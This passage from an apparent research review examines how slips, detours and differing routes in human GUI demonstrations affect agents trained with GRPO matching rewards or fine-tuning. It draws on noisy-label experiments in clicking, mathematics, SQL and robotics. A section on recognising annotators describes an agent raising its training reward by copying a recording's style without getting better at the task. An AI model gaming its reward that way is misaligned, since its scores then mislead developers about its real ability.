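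They then thin out the early steps in the GRPO data because many tasks begin on the same home screen. This is reasonable, but it shifts the balance further toward long recordings. For instance, if they removed half of the first four steps, a four-step recording would keep two examples and an eight-step one would keep six, so the longer recording would have three times as many examples instead of twice as many. Many recordings are long only because the task is long, so the extra weight doesn't always go to detours.

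Rewarding the agent for finishing the task does not by itself solve this. *ClawGUI* (2026) points out that standard GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so an early misclick counts as much as the decisive last action. *ClawGUI* instead uses GiGPO, a variant that compares steps taken from the same screen and discounts the final reward more for steps further from the end.

If an agent had made the eight steps in the address example itself, this would penalize the detour. The account menu appears at step 2, where the agent clicked Wish list, and at step 4, where it clicked Orders. With a discount of 5% per step, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.74 at step 2 and 0.81 at step 4, so clicking Orders gets the higher value. A matching reward can't reflect this difference, because it scores each step without regard to what came after.

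### Why scattered slips may average out while habits stay

So far, we have considered each state separately. But the model uses the same parameters in every state, and account menus look much alike from shop to shop. Suppose the training data contains 100 such menus on which the task calls for clicking Orders. The annotator clicked Orders on 90 of them and clicked various other items by mistake on the other 10.

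If the model can't tell these menus apart, its policy may click Orders on some attempts and Wish list on others. On average, a group with Orders as the reference and a group with Wish list as the reference push that policy equally hard in opposite directions. Orders is the more common reference, so GRPO moves the policy toward clicking it nearly every time. Supervised fine-tuning instead minimizes its loss by reproducing the proportions in the data, so a model that samples its answers would click a wrong item about 10% of the time.

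J gives a similar picture when it is calculated over all states together. The calculation assumes that the policy is equally likely to choose a valid action in every state and that, where the reference is good, 80% of its valid choices match it. It also assumes the worst case for the flawed states, in which every invalid choice matches the slip. If 11% of the references are wrong, as Leung and colleagues found, J is 0.89 × 0.8 − 0.11 = 0.60. If 20% are wrong, J is 0.44. The overall direction is still right, although the direction at each flawed state is wrong.

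Whether the good states rescue the flawed ones depends on how much learning carries over between them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues prove a result about this for GRPO. It requires that the model starts out preferring the correct answer to the wrong label, and that an update on a clean example also helps on mislabeled ones, with a strength γ. Correct answers then gain ground even on mislabeled examples, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

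γ·C / (γ·C + N)

where C and N are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabeled examples. If C and N are equal and γ is 1, up to half of the labels can be wrong. If γ is 0.25, the limit is one fifth, which is uncomfortably close to the error rates in AndroidControl. Their experiments are on mathematics problems, so they don't show how large γ is for menus and buttons.

The help from clean examples also seems to fade with training. In the same experiments, accuracy on mislabeled problems at first rose along with accuracy on clean ones, but later fell behind. A GUI agent that trains on the same recordings for long enough can presumably learn to recognize one particular shop's menu and repeat the mistake recorded there.

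Averaging across annotators removes only the errors they don't share. If 90 of 100 annotators reach their orders through the menu and never use the search box, the menu wins the vote, and the agent learns this habit as firmly as it learns to click Orders. Training can narrow the agent's behavior even with a perfect reward. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO tends to settle on one good answer out of several, usually the one that the model favored at the start. A matching reward instead steers the agent toward the answer that most annotators chose.

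A shared habit of this kind is mostly harmless because the menu works, but a shared weakness is worse. Suppose the Edit address button is small and gray, and 60 of 100 annotators scroll down before they notice it. Scrolling is then the majority choice at the top of the order page, and the agent learns to scroll past a button it can see. Slips can also be systematic, for instance if the menu rows are so narrow that people keep hitting the one above. The harm an error does in training therefore depends more on whether it recurs in the same kind of state than on how bad it is.

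Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that real annotation errors are often of this recurring kind, which is one reason they doubt corrections that assume random errors at a known rate. They also trained a model on mathematics problems where the answers marked correct were the model's own wrong answers. It received 149% more reward on average than a model training on the right answers, and its output became less varied, an effect they call a confirmation bias loop.

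A stray click on Wish list is unlikely to start such a loop, because it is unrelated to the agent's usual mistakes, but a confusing interface might. If a shop hides past orders behind an icon that looks like a settings button, annotators and agents are both likely to try the wrong icon first, and the agent then receives the matching reward for its mistake.

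## What happens when annotators do the same task differently?

Two annotators can both do a task well but take different steps. To change an order's delivery address, one might type the order number into the shop's search box, while another opens the Account menu. Both reach the order, but a reward based on matching the recording counts only the recorded route as right. How much this matters depends on how often people diverge, which has been measured most directly on very short tasks.

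### How often do people take the same steps?

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, recorded one person doing 2,910 small web tasks, such as setting a slider or filtering a table. Two more people then did 278 of the tasks, to check whether the first person's habits had skewed the results. Each pair of people took exactly the same number of steps on 71% to 84% of tasks. On average, each person's action count was 1.05 times the median of the others. These differences were much smaller than those between people and AI agents, which took 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as people on the tasks the agents solved.

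The setting strongly favored agreement between annotators. The tasks took about three steps on average, and at least half took no more than two. Each person did every task twice, and Guan and colleagues kept the shorter successful attempt, which probably removed many slips and detours.

Two people can also take the same number of steps but different actions. In one task, which is to find the late invoices in euros, a person can filter by payment status and then currency, or in the reverse order. A matching reward would compare a click on one filter with a click on the other and count a miss. The share of tasks on which two people took exactly the same actions is therefore at most 71% to 84%, and may be much lower.

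Longer tasks give people more chances to diverge. If agreement on the step count shrinks by the same factor with every extra step, people who agree on 71% to 84% of three-step tasks would agree on only 12% to 34% of tasks with 18.6 steps, the average length in AgentNet. This is a rough extrapolation, and the real figure could be quite different.

*WONDERBREAD* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,928 recordings of 598 web tasks, which took 7.8 steps on average. At least four annotators recorded each task. They rehearsed it first, aimed for the most direct route, and started over if they made a mistake. One task was to find a shop's best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022. Two annotators' written guides list the same seven actions in the same order, from opening Reports to clicking Show Report. Even after rehearsing, the two then differed in how much they checked. One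 read the answer off the table, while the other scrolled to the bottom of the page to check every row.

Without rehearsal, the spread can be far wider. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) had four people track a colored dot through image data five times each, with minimal instructions. Three of them averaged between 71 and 118 steps, so the slowest took about 1.7 times as many steps as the fastest. The fourth averaged 392, almost all of them navigation, and rarely placed marks at the same depth as the others, so the researchers left this person out of their comparisons. Four people are a tiny sample, and marking images is unlike ordering something online. Still, a ratio of 1.7 among competent people suggests that the ratio of 1.05 is particular to short tasks.

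Some tasks don't even have a common end point. In *GUIDE* (2026), people who had to design a music festival poster or a bakery logo produced markedly different results, so one person's clicks are hardly a useful reference for another person's design.

### Agreeing about an action is different from choosing it

People who judge actions often agree closely. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, had three annotators label 2,264 steps taken by AI agents as either aligned with the user's task or one of three kinds of deviation. The annotators' agreement on the resulting benchmark, MisActBench, was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84.

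Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, the share of annotator pairs that gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. P_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each label's share of all labels and adding up the squares. Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Correcting for chance matters when one label dominates. If 90% of labels are "fine" and 10% are "wrong", two people who label at random in those proportions will agree 82% of the time.

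In MisActBench, about 56% of the final labels are "aligned", and the three kinds of deviation make up about 25%, 10% and 9%. The agreement expected by chance (P_e) is therefore about 0.39, so a kappa of 0.84 means that pairs of annotators agreed on roughly 90% of the steps.

This is weak evidence of whether the annotators would have acted alike. Under Ning and colleagues' definition, an action can be inefficient or exploratory and still count as aligned, as long as it is a genuine attempt to advance the task. Clicking the search box and opening the Account menu both count, and the needless scroll at step 6 of the address example probably does too. Three annotators could approve all of these actions and still each do the task differently.

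Suppose 60% of annotators search for the order and 40% browse to it through the menu. Two annotators picked at random make the same choice 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). If the split is the same on every such screen, the expected agreement by chance is also 52%, so kappa for their choices is zero. The same annotators might still all agree that both choices are fine.

Judging is harder when annotators must decide how good an action is. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), three trained annotators label candidate actions on phones. The most subjective part is distinguishing a suboptimal action from one that makes no progress, and detours and exploratory actions call for this judgment. When the annotators disagree, the researchers run the action in a phone emulator to see whether the task moves forward.

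### Why the reward favors the majority's habit

Now suppose an agent trains on recordings with this 60/40 split, and nothing on the screen reveals who made which recording. If the agent searches with probability s, and a match counts as 1 and a miss as 0, its expected reward is:

0.6 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2 × s

A policy that searches as often as the annotators do (s = 0.6) scores 0.52, while one that always searches (s = 1) scores 0.60. The score rises with s, so the reward is highest when the agent never browses, even though browsing works just as well.

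GRPO moves the policy toward searching as long as the agent sometimes searches and sometimes browses. In a large group of samples, the advantages (rewards relative to the group's average, divided by its spread) produce a push of √(s(1 − s)) toward the recorded action, where s is the agent's probability of searching. The recorded action is a search in 60% of cases and browsing in 40%, so the average push toward searching is 0.2 × √(s(1 − s)). This is positive whenever s is between 0 and 1, but small near both ends. A model that hardly ever searches at the start may therefore take a long time to switch. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can also prevent it from switching completely.

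Supervised fine-tuning instead reproduces the annotators' shares, since its loss, −0.6 log s − 0.4 log(1 − s), is lowest at s = 0.6. But the difference between the two methods may disappear when people use the agent. Wang and colleagues evaluated their models at temperature 0, where a model always outputs its most probable next word. At that setting, an agent fine-tuned on the 60/40 split would also search practically every time.

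On this screen, no agent can score above 0.60 on average. If ten such steps follow one another and the annotators' choices are independent, an agent that always takes the majority's route matches all ten in only 0.6% of recordings (0.6 to the power of 10), even if it completes every task. At each step, the agent's action is valid but differs from 40% of the recordings, and each of these mismatches is a false negative.

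Real tasks are less extreme, because many steps have only one sensible action. If three of the ten steps have a 60/40 split and everyone agrees on the other seven, the agent can score up to 0.88 on average and match all ten steps 22% of the time.

Choices within one recording are also unlikely to be independent. If each annotator either always searches or always browses, an agent that always searches matches all ten steps in 60% of recordings. An agent that sees the annotator's earlier actions can match the first step 60% of the time and then copy the annotator's style for the other nine, which gives it an average score of 0.96. It scores higher because it has learned to continue in the style of the recording, not because it is better at the task.

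### Can an agent recognize the annotator?

Screenshots, like earlier actions, can give clues to who made a recording. On a personal computer, they may show the owner's wallpaper, icons, bookmarks and preferred language. AgentNet's annotators worked on their own computers, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026) also uses human demonstrations from personalized desktop environments, so current training data includes these traces.

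If a model could identify every annotator from these traces, it could search or browse on each screen as its annotator did, and the highest possible score would rise from 0.60 to 1. If it could identify only half of the annotators, with the same mix of habits as the whole group, the highest possible score would be 0.80. Either way, the training reward would rise without the agent getting any better at changing addresses.

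On a new user's computer, the agent's choice between searching and browsing might then depend on the wallpaper. This is harmless if both routes work, but worse if the agent has learned to scroll past the Edit address button on desktops that resemble those of a few inattentive annotators. Offline step accuracy would not reveal the problem if the test recordings came from the same annotators, so testing on recordings by people absent from the training data would be more informative.

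Annotators' habits differ by operating system. In Wang and colleagues' data, scrolls make up 5.5% of actions on macOS, 4.5% on Windows and 2.1% on Ubuntu. They attribute the heavier scrolling on macOS to trackpads. Some of the gap may also come from differences in the tasks people did on each system. The operating system is easy to recognize in most screenshots, so a model can learn to scroll more on a Mac even though the model doesn't use a trackpad.

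Phone recordings also contain personal traces. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) analyzed recordings by 83 people using their own phones and looked for labels that only one user of an app had, such as a shop's name in an order list. Six agents' success rates were on average 4.9 percentage points lower on screens with such labels. The tasks also varied from screen to screen, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Even if they do, the result shows that personal content can confuse agents, not that agents learn the phone owner's habits.

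*FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected phone recordings from 95 people, who recorded everyday tasks for a month, at an average of 11.1 steps per task. The paper compared the action sequences for similar requests by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Sequences were more alike within one person or age group than between age groups. This suggests that people have stable habits, but the evidence is weak because the requests were not identical and the recorded actions include click coordinates, so differences between phones may explain part of the gap.

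Yang, Li and colleagues also tested whether a model can follow a person's habits. They gave it a user's profile and that user's past actions on a similar task. They then divided the similarity between the model's actions and the user's by the similarity between the model's actions and those of someone in another group. The ratio was 0.95 before fine-tuning, which means the model's actions were about as similar to the user's as to the other person's, and 1.42 after fine-tuning on 16,000 recordings.

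A model can therefore learn to imitate an individual when it has an example to copy. Users may want this from a personal assistant, and Yang, Li and colleagues treat it as a goal. Their experiment doesn't show that a model can infer habits from a desktop layout alone. But they warn that details in screenshots can identify a person even after anonymization, so screenshots probably contain clues a model could use.

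### Combining several people's recordings

Developers could depend less on any one person by recording several people doing each task, but this multiplies the cost. Annotating AgentNet's roughly 22,000 tasks cost about $20,000, so recording each task five times would have cost about $100,000. Mind2Web has only one recording per task.

Suppose ten people record the address task. The table shows what they do when they first reach each screen, and which actions would earn a reward under two simple rules.

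| Screen | What the annotators do | Accept any recorded action | Take the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | 6 search, 4 click Account | Both | Searching only |
| Account menu | 3 click Orders, 1 clicks Wish list | Both, including the slip | Orders only |
| Order page, top | 6 scroll down, 4 click Edit address | Both, including the needless scroll | The needless scroll only |

Only four people reach the account menu, because the other six use the search box. Both rules compare recordings that pass through the same screen, so the more the routes differ, the fewer recordings the rules can use.

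#### Accepting any recorded action

*ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, accepts any recorded route. It merges several people's recordings of a task into a graph whose nodes are screens and whose arrows are recorded actions. An agent succeeds if its actions lead to the final node and it then declares the task finished. The agent can switch from one annotator's route to another's at any screen they share.

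This removes many false negatives, but it also adds every annotator's mistakes to the accepted actions. If one annotator clicked Wish list and went back, that loop becomes part of the graph. The risk grows with the number of annotators. If each has a 5% chance of a slip on a given screen, ten annotators have about a 40% chance of adding at least one.

An annotator's slip does less harm when the training reward accepts any recorded action than when the slip is the only reference. Suppose the agent clicks Orders, the correct choice, 75% of the time and Wish list 25%. J, the chance that a good answer earns the reward minus the chance that a bad one does, is −1 if Wish list is the only reference and 0 if both clicks earn the reward. With both accepted, training neither teaches the slip nor corrects it. The same is true when most annotators make the mistake, as long as at least one did the right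 thing.

AgentNetBench, a test set made from 100 AgentNet tasks, also accepts several actions per step. Wang and colleagues reviewed the tasks by hand, removing redundant actions and adding other valid options themselves instead of taking them from other annotators. This has an advantage over merging recordings, because a reviewer can add a route that nobody recorded and leave out a common mistake. But the tasks average 17.6 steps, so reviewing all of AgentNet this way would take a huge amount of work. Having a model suggest the alternatives would require less human work.

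#### Taking the majority

A majority vote works well for removing scattered mistakes. Suppose five annotators each independently make a mistake on 20% of steps. Even if all the annotators who are wrong on a step make the same mistake, the majority is wrong on only 5.8% of steps.

The vote also rejects valid actions that only a minority of annotators take, so browsing to the order gets no reward. If most annotators make the same mistake, such as scrolling at the top of the order page, the vote makes that mistake the only accepted action.

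The result can depend on how the votes are counted. If the six annotators scroll back up and then click Edit address, the recordings contain ten clicks on that button and six scrolls, all made from the top of the page. A vote that pools all visits to the screen therefore picks the click, which is correct. Pooling works for mistakes that people undo before finishing the task, but not for a roundabout route that they follow to the end.

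#### Weighting people by skill

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate how reliable people are when nobody knows the right answers. Their method can start from the majority's answer to each question. It estimates how often each person gives each wrong answer, then uses these error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

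In the simplest case, with two possible answers and independent errors, a person who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one person at 90% outvotes five at 60%.

Weighting annotators by their accuracy can let a correct minority outvote the majority. Suppose two annotators click Edit address immediately and three scroll down. If the two have been right on 90% of other steps and the three on 70%, their total weights are 4.39 and 2.54, so Edit address wins. The method gets this right only because the two careful annotators were accurate on other steps. If most people make the same mistakes throughout the dataset, the careful annotators will look unreliable and lose weight.

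The method also assumes that each question has one right answer. This makes sense for a diagnosis but not for a choice between searching and browsing. Someone who usually browses while most others search would appear less skilled.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, adapted the idea to recorded actions. Their method, ILEED, treats each person's actions as a mixture of a good shared policy and random choices. A more skilled person has a smaller random part, and a person's skill can vary between states. ILEED learns the shared policy and everyone's skill together. Because it generalizes across similar states, it doesn't need several people to record the same task.

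Treating errors as random choices works fairly well for slips but poorly for a mistake that 60% of people make, because the method treats that mistake as part of the good policy. ILEED may then rate the people who spot the button immediately as less skilled on that screen.

Another option is to compare whole recordings and keep the best. Wornow and colleagues had annotators watch the recordings of 162 tasks and rank them by quality. They also had three models rank the written guides for these tasks, and the models' rankings barely correlated with the people's (0.06 at most, where 1 is a perfect match). The models were from 2024, and the recordings may have differed little in quality because the annotators had all rehearsed a direct route.

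If all ten annotators scroll past the Edit address button, none of these ways of combining their recordings can reveal the mistake. This is a realistic worry because Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not know the most efficient methods, such as keyboard shortcuts. Someone has to look at the screen again or try the button to find out that the scroll is unnecessary.

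## What have experiments with flawed demonstrations found?

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of human errors in interface recordings and trained an agent on each version with a reward for matching the recorded actions. The closest experiments use artificial errors, change several things at once, or study mathematics, databases or robots. Together they suggest that an error rate of around 20%, like AndroidControl's, lowers accuracy by a few points. The drop is larger when the agent already tends to make the same mistakes.

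### Wrong click targets

The closest experiment is by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*. They used GRPO to train vision-language models to click the element that an instruction describes, and rewarded clicks inside the target box. The training data was 500 examples from ScreenSpot, a collection of phone, web and desktop screens. To create errors, they moved a set share of the boxes to random places elsewhere on the screen. They then tested each model on 500 other examples with correct boxes.

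| Model | Before training (%) | All boxes correct (%) | 20% wrong (%) | 50% wrong (%) | All wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 11.2 | 55.2 | 50.0 | 32.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.2 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 61.2 | 37.4 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 48.6 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 56.8 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.6 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 76.2 | 71.0 |

Making 20% of the boxes wrong lowered the strongest model's score by 0.4 points, or two clicks out of 500. The weakest model lost 5.2 points at the same error rate and 22.4 points when half the boxes were wrong, but it also had far more to learn. The four models were more alike in the share of the improvement from correct boxes that they kept, which was 80% to 97% with 20% of the boxes wrong and 45% to 63% with half wrong.

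Even when every box was wrong, no model ended up worse than it started. Xu and colleagues think this is probably because a model that knows where the button is will rarely click a random spot elsewhere on the screen, so it learns nothing from many of the wrong boxes.

The wrong boxes may still lower scores even when they don't replace correct ones. When Xu and colleagues kept all 500 correct examples and added 250 wrong ones, the strongest model scored 78.0% instead of 82.2%. But the scores did not fall steadily as they added errors, and with 500 test items, chance alone can move a score by two or three points.

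Human slips are probably worse than these random boxes, because a person who misses Orders tends to hit the row above it, and an agent might well click that row too. The experiment also has no detours or exploratory actions, because each example is a single click on an element the instruction describes.

### Magma-R1 and the case for small, clean datasets

In a project that dealt with human errors in interface recordings, Leung and colleagues trained the agent Magma-R1 with GRPO on 2,400 samples. They compared it with InfiGUI-R1, which another team had trained on more than 31,000 original AndroidControl samples. On the corrected version of the harder items, Magma-R1 scored 75.3% and InfiGUI-R1 scored 70.7%. Leung and colleagues conclude that the quality of training data matters more than its quantity.

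The comparison can't show this, because the two agents differ in much more than their labels. Magma-R1's reward for a click decreases with distance from the recorded point, following a bell curve. Its training batches contain more typing and scrolling than the raw recordings do, so that clicks don't dominate rarer actions. InfiGUI-R1 had a separate training stage for spatial reasoning. Any of these differences could explain the 4.6-point gap.

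It is unclear whether Magma-R1 trained on corrected labels. The paper's text describes the model's 2,400 training samples as selected from the curated data, but the pseudocode draws them from the original dataset. If the text is right, some training items may also be in the test, because the curated data and the test benchmark share the name AndroidControl-Curated.

The size of the lead also depends on the scoring. Magma-R1 trails InfiGUI-R1 by 1.4 points on the original benchmark and leads by only 1.5 under the looser click rule, so most of its lead appears only on the benchmark that its own developers corrected.

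The success with 2,400 samples is less surprising than it sounds. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model with GRPO on eight problems. Its accuracy on a standard test rose by about 30 points, and a run with 2,048 problems was no better at the same stage of training. Reinforcement learning of this kind can produce large gains from very little data, even if the data has not been cleaned.

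A proper test would train the same model twice on the same 2,400 steps, once with the original reference actions and once with corrected ones. If 11% of the references are wrong, only about 270 labels would differ, so the effect could easily be too small to detect with a few hundred test items.

Two other studies of GUI agents measured the effect of data quality, but not of human errors. In *BrowserForge* (2026), an agent fine-tuned on raw web trajectories completed 24.0% of live tasks, compared with 33.3% with the full cleaning pipeline. The raw set included failed and unfinished runs, which are much cruder flaws than a misclick in a successful recording. *GUICrafter* (2026) varied the share of screens in the first stage of training that had missing, overlapping or disordered element labels. More faults made the model worse at locating elements, but a second stage of training removed much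 of the difference. An agent trained first on action matching and then with rewards for finished tasks may recover similarly.

### Wrong answers in mathematics

The effect of wrong labels on GRPO has been studied most thoroughly in mathematics, where some early results suggested that the correctness of labels hardly matters. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, a model trained entirely on wrong answers scored within 5% of one trained on right answers.

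Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had marked a right answer wrong because it was written in a different notation. They had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem, then used a program and a second model to compare these with the "wrong" answers. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with answers that really were wrong.

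They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers, all of which the model itself had produced. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on two sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, right or wrong. The gains that Shao and colleagues saw therefore seem to have come partly from correct labels left in the data and partly from learning the answer format. Learning the format may also explain why the weakest model in the click experiment improved a little even when every target was wrong.

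Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell less when fewer answers were wrong, but they found no share of wrong answers that was harmless. Accuracy fell by 1.5% on average when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were.

Rahman and colleagues are more optimistic, having tested seven combinations of model and subject with some correct answers replaced by the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most combinations performed about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models on mathematics and science kept improving even with 70% wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen on puzzles about graphs, got noticeably worse at 50%. The disagreement with Zhu and Kang is partly about what counts as a small loss, but the model clearly matters too. Rahman and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how much relevant material each saw before reinforcement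 learning. By analogy, an agent that already knows online shops well might ignore a few misclicks in demonstrations there, but be misled by them in unfamiliar accounting software.

Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same whatever the share of wrong labels, so the model learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. A rise in the matching reward during training therefore doesn't show that the recordings are good.

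### Does it matter which wrong answers?

Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested their distinction between inactive and active wrong labels by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to produce, and the active ones were mistakes it had just made. The table gives the model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8% before training.

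| Share of wrong labels | Labels the model rarely produces (%) | The model's own mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% of labels wrong, the model still improved a lot when the wrong labels were answers it rarely produced, but became worse than at the start when they were its own mistakes. *DE-Venus* (2026) repeated the design with the same model and also reported a sharp drop in performance when the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes. With 30% to 70% of labels wrong, the two kinds of wrong label gave similar results on mathematics. The results differed more on tests of other subjects, where the averages with 50% of labels wrong were 57.2% and 49.1%.

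Human slips should fall somewhere between the two columns. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, argues that a weak model is often wrong but rarely makes exactly the same mistake as the model that labeled its data. This holds less well for a menu with seven items, where an agent that clicks the wrong item has a fair chance of picking the same wrong item as the annotator. Two wrong answers to a mathematics problem are less likely to match because they can be any numbers.

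One result doesn't fit this account. Zhu and Kang also trained on random answers, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000. The model should rarely have matched these, yet it ended up 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. Rare matches may be the reason, because each can have a large effect. If only one sample in a group of 16 matches, it gets an advantage of +3.87, however bad its reasoning. Random click targets did no such damage in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and it's not clear why.

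### From mathematics to interface steps

GRPO works the same way on clicks as on equations, so wrong labels that match the agent's own mistakes should be more harmful than other wrong labels in interface tasks too. How much harm they would do is much less certain, because clean labels probably help less in interface tasks to begin with. Nearly all of these math problems have one right answer, whereas even clean recordings of interface steps produce false negatives.

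Small losses in accuracy at each step add up over a task. Suppose flawed labels lower an agent's accuracy from 90% to 88% per step. If every step has to be right, its success rate on ten-step tasks falls from 35% to 28%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which would shrink this gap.

Some of the "wrong" answers in Shao and colleagues' experiment were correct, and the missing experiment on interfaces could have the same problem. If a check marks recorded actions as flawed merely because they're unusual, many of the "flawed" actions will be valid, and training on flawed actions will look safer than it is.

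### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors in BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions, each paired with a database query meant to answer it. One author corrected each of 600 random training items, and another checked the correction. They found 372 of the items (62%) were wrong. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. A model earned the full reward if its query returned the same result as the reference query.

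On a separate test set with corrected answers, the models trained on the original items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate. This is the best evidence that ordinary human errors in the references damage this kind of training, because only the annotations differ between the two versions and nobody planted the errors.

But the error rate is about three times AndroidControl's 20%, and Zhu and Kang tried no rates in between. If the loss grows in proportion to the share of errors, my rough guess is that a 20% error rate would lower accuracy by about 2% to 4%. The errors also come mostly from ambiguous questions and misunderstood data, so they are more like changing the billing address instead of the delivery address than clicking a row too high. And because the reward compares results, a differently written query that returns the right table is still rewarded, while a click on a different valid button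 usually isn't.

### Detours in robot demonstrations

Robotics has a longer history of such experiments. In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues released robomimic, a collection of demonstrations in which people steer robot arms. For several simulated tasks, it has 200 demonstrations by one proficient operator and 300 by six operators of mixed skill. Policies generally did worse with the mixed set on the harder tasks, although it was larger. The drop was smaller for policies with memory of earlier steps. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of clumsiness and differences in style, because the mixed set has both.

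Later researchers tried to separate the causes by adding specific flaws to demonstrations. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) compared real people with simulated teachers whose actions contained random noise. In one task the two groups earned similar average rewards, 12.3 for the people and 13.1 for the simulated teachers, though teachers with the same score can make quite different mistakes. The paper still calls testing with real human data essential.

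In the most direct study of detours, *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (November 2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team trained four policies to move blocks with a two-armed robot. Each learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. On average, the flawed demonstrations had wrist paths 33% longer than the clean ones and 1.8 times as much jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes).

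| Measure | 0% flawed | 20% flawed | 50% flawed | 80% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path in demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Path of trained policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Jerk in demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of trained policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Policy's time to finish (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

As the share of flawed demonstrations rose from 0% to 80%, the policies reproduced about 90% of the added path length but only 45% of the added jerk. One plausible reason is that jerky movements vary between demonstrations and partly cancel out, while a detour leads the arm through places where most of the data takes the longer route. Completion time rose by 29% overall, and nearly half of that increase had appeared by the time 20% of the demonstrations were flawed. Checking only whether the robot had moved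 the blocks could miss all of these effects.

The team used imitation, which is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to a matching reward. Because a matching reward favors the majority's choice, a model trained with GRPO might never take a detour that 20% of annotators took and always take one that 80% took. Nobody seems to have tested this. The robot results also come from one task and one type of policy, and the team notes that some experiments used a single training run.

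Software agents can copy a detour from a demonstration without any training. In *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in Salesforce's business software, an agent without a demonstration went straight to the Report tab. When given an annotator's demonstration to follow, it opened the App Launcher first, as the annotator had.

Another experiment by the Maniformer team showed that extra movements are not always flaws. A robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, but the block was outside its camera's initial view. When operators used their knowledge of the block's location to reach straight for it, the trained policies chose the nearer hand 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials.

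The direct demonstrations were shorter, but they left out the information the choice was based on. Similarly, an annotator working on a computer who remembers an order number can type it without opening the email that contains it. This shortens the recording, but an agent that learns from it never sees where the number came from.

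## How are demonstrations cleaned before their steps become labels?

Cleaning a demonstration mostly means deciding which steps a model should learn from. The best evidence that this helps comes from agents' own attempts at web tasks. When researchers stopped using the faulty steps as labels, the trained agent's average success rate rose from 29.9% to 39.6%. There is less evidence that cleaning helps with human recordings. Most cleaning methods are designed for supervised fine-tuning, and nobody seems to have measured how much they help an agent trained with a reward for matching the demonstrated actions.

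### Rules for raw events and whole recordings

Wang and colleagues merge raw events in AgentNet's human recordings using rules that remove clutter but not mistakes. In the address example, the rules would merge a dozen small turns of the mouse wheel into the single scroll down at step 6. They would keep the scroll back up at step 7 as a separate step and leave the click on Wish list unchanged.

People also checked every AgentNet task and rated it as rejected, ok, good or excellent. The ratings depended on how clear the goal was and how varied and complex the task was, not on whether each step was right. Annotators had to choose tasks with more than 15 steps, and recordings with fewer than five steps were excluded. Neither rule discourages detours, and a detour could help an annotator reach the required length.

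In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) also cleaned recordings, which two people made in a single day on their own Windows computers. After each task, the annotator could discard the recording or rewrite the task description to match what had happened. For example, if an annotator misread the instruction and changed the billing address by mistake, the new description "change the billing address" makes every recorded step a valid reference action. Wang and colleagues similarly use a language model to rewrite vague goals so that they fit the recording better.

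He, Jin and Liu then removed faulty steps and recordings using rules they don't list, which left 312 recordings for supervised fine-tuning. They saw no need for further checks, because people are good at using computers and the annotators could throw out bad recordings. These are fair reasons to think the tasks were completed, but weaker reasons to think the recordings contain no slips that an annotator noticed and undid.

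### Comparing the screens before and after an action

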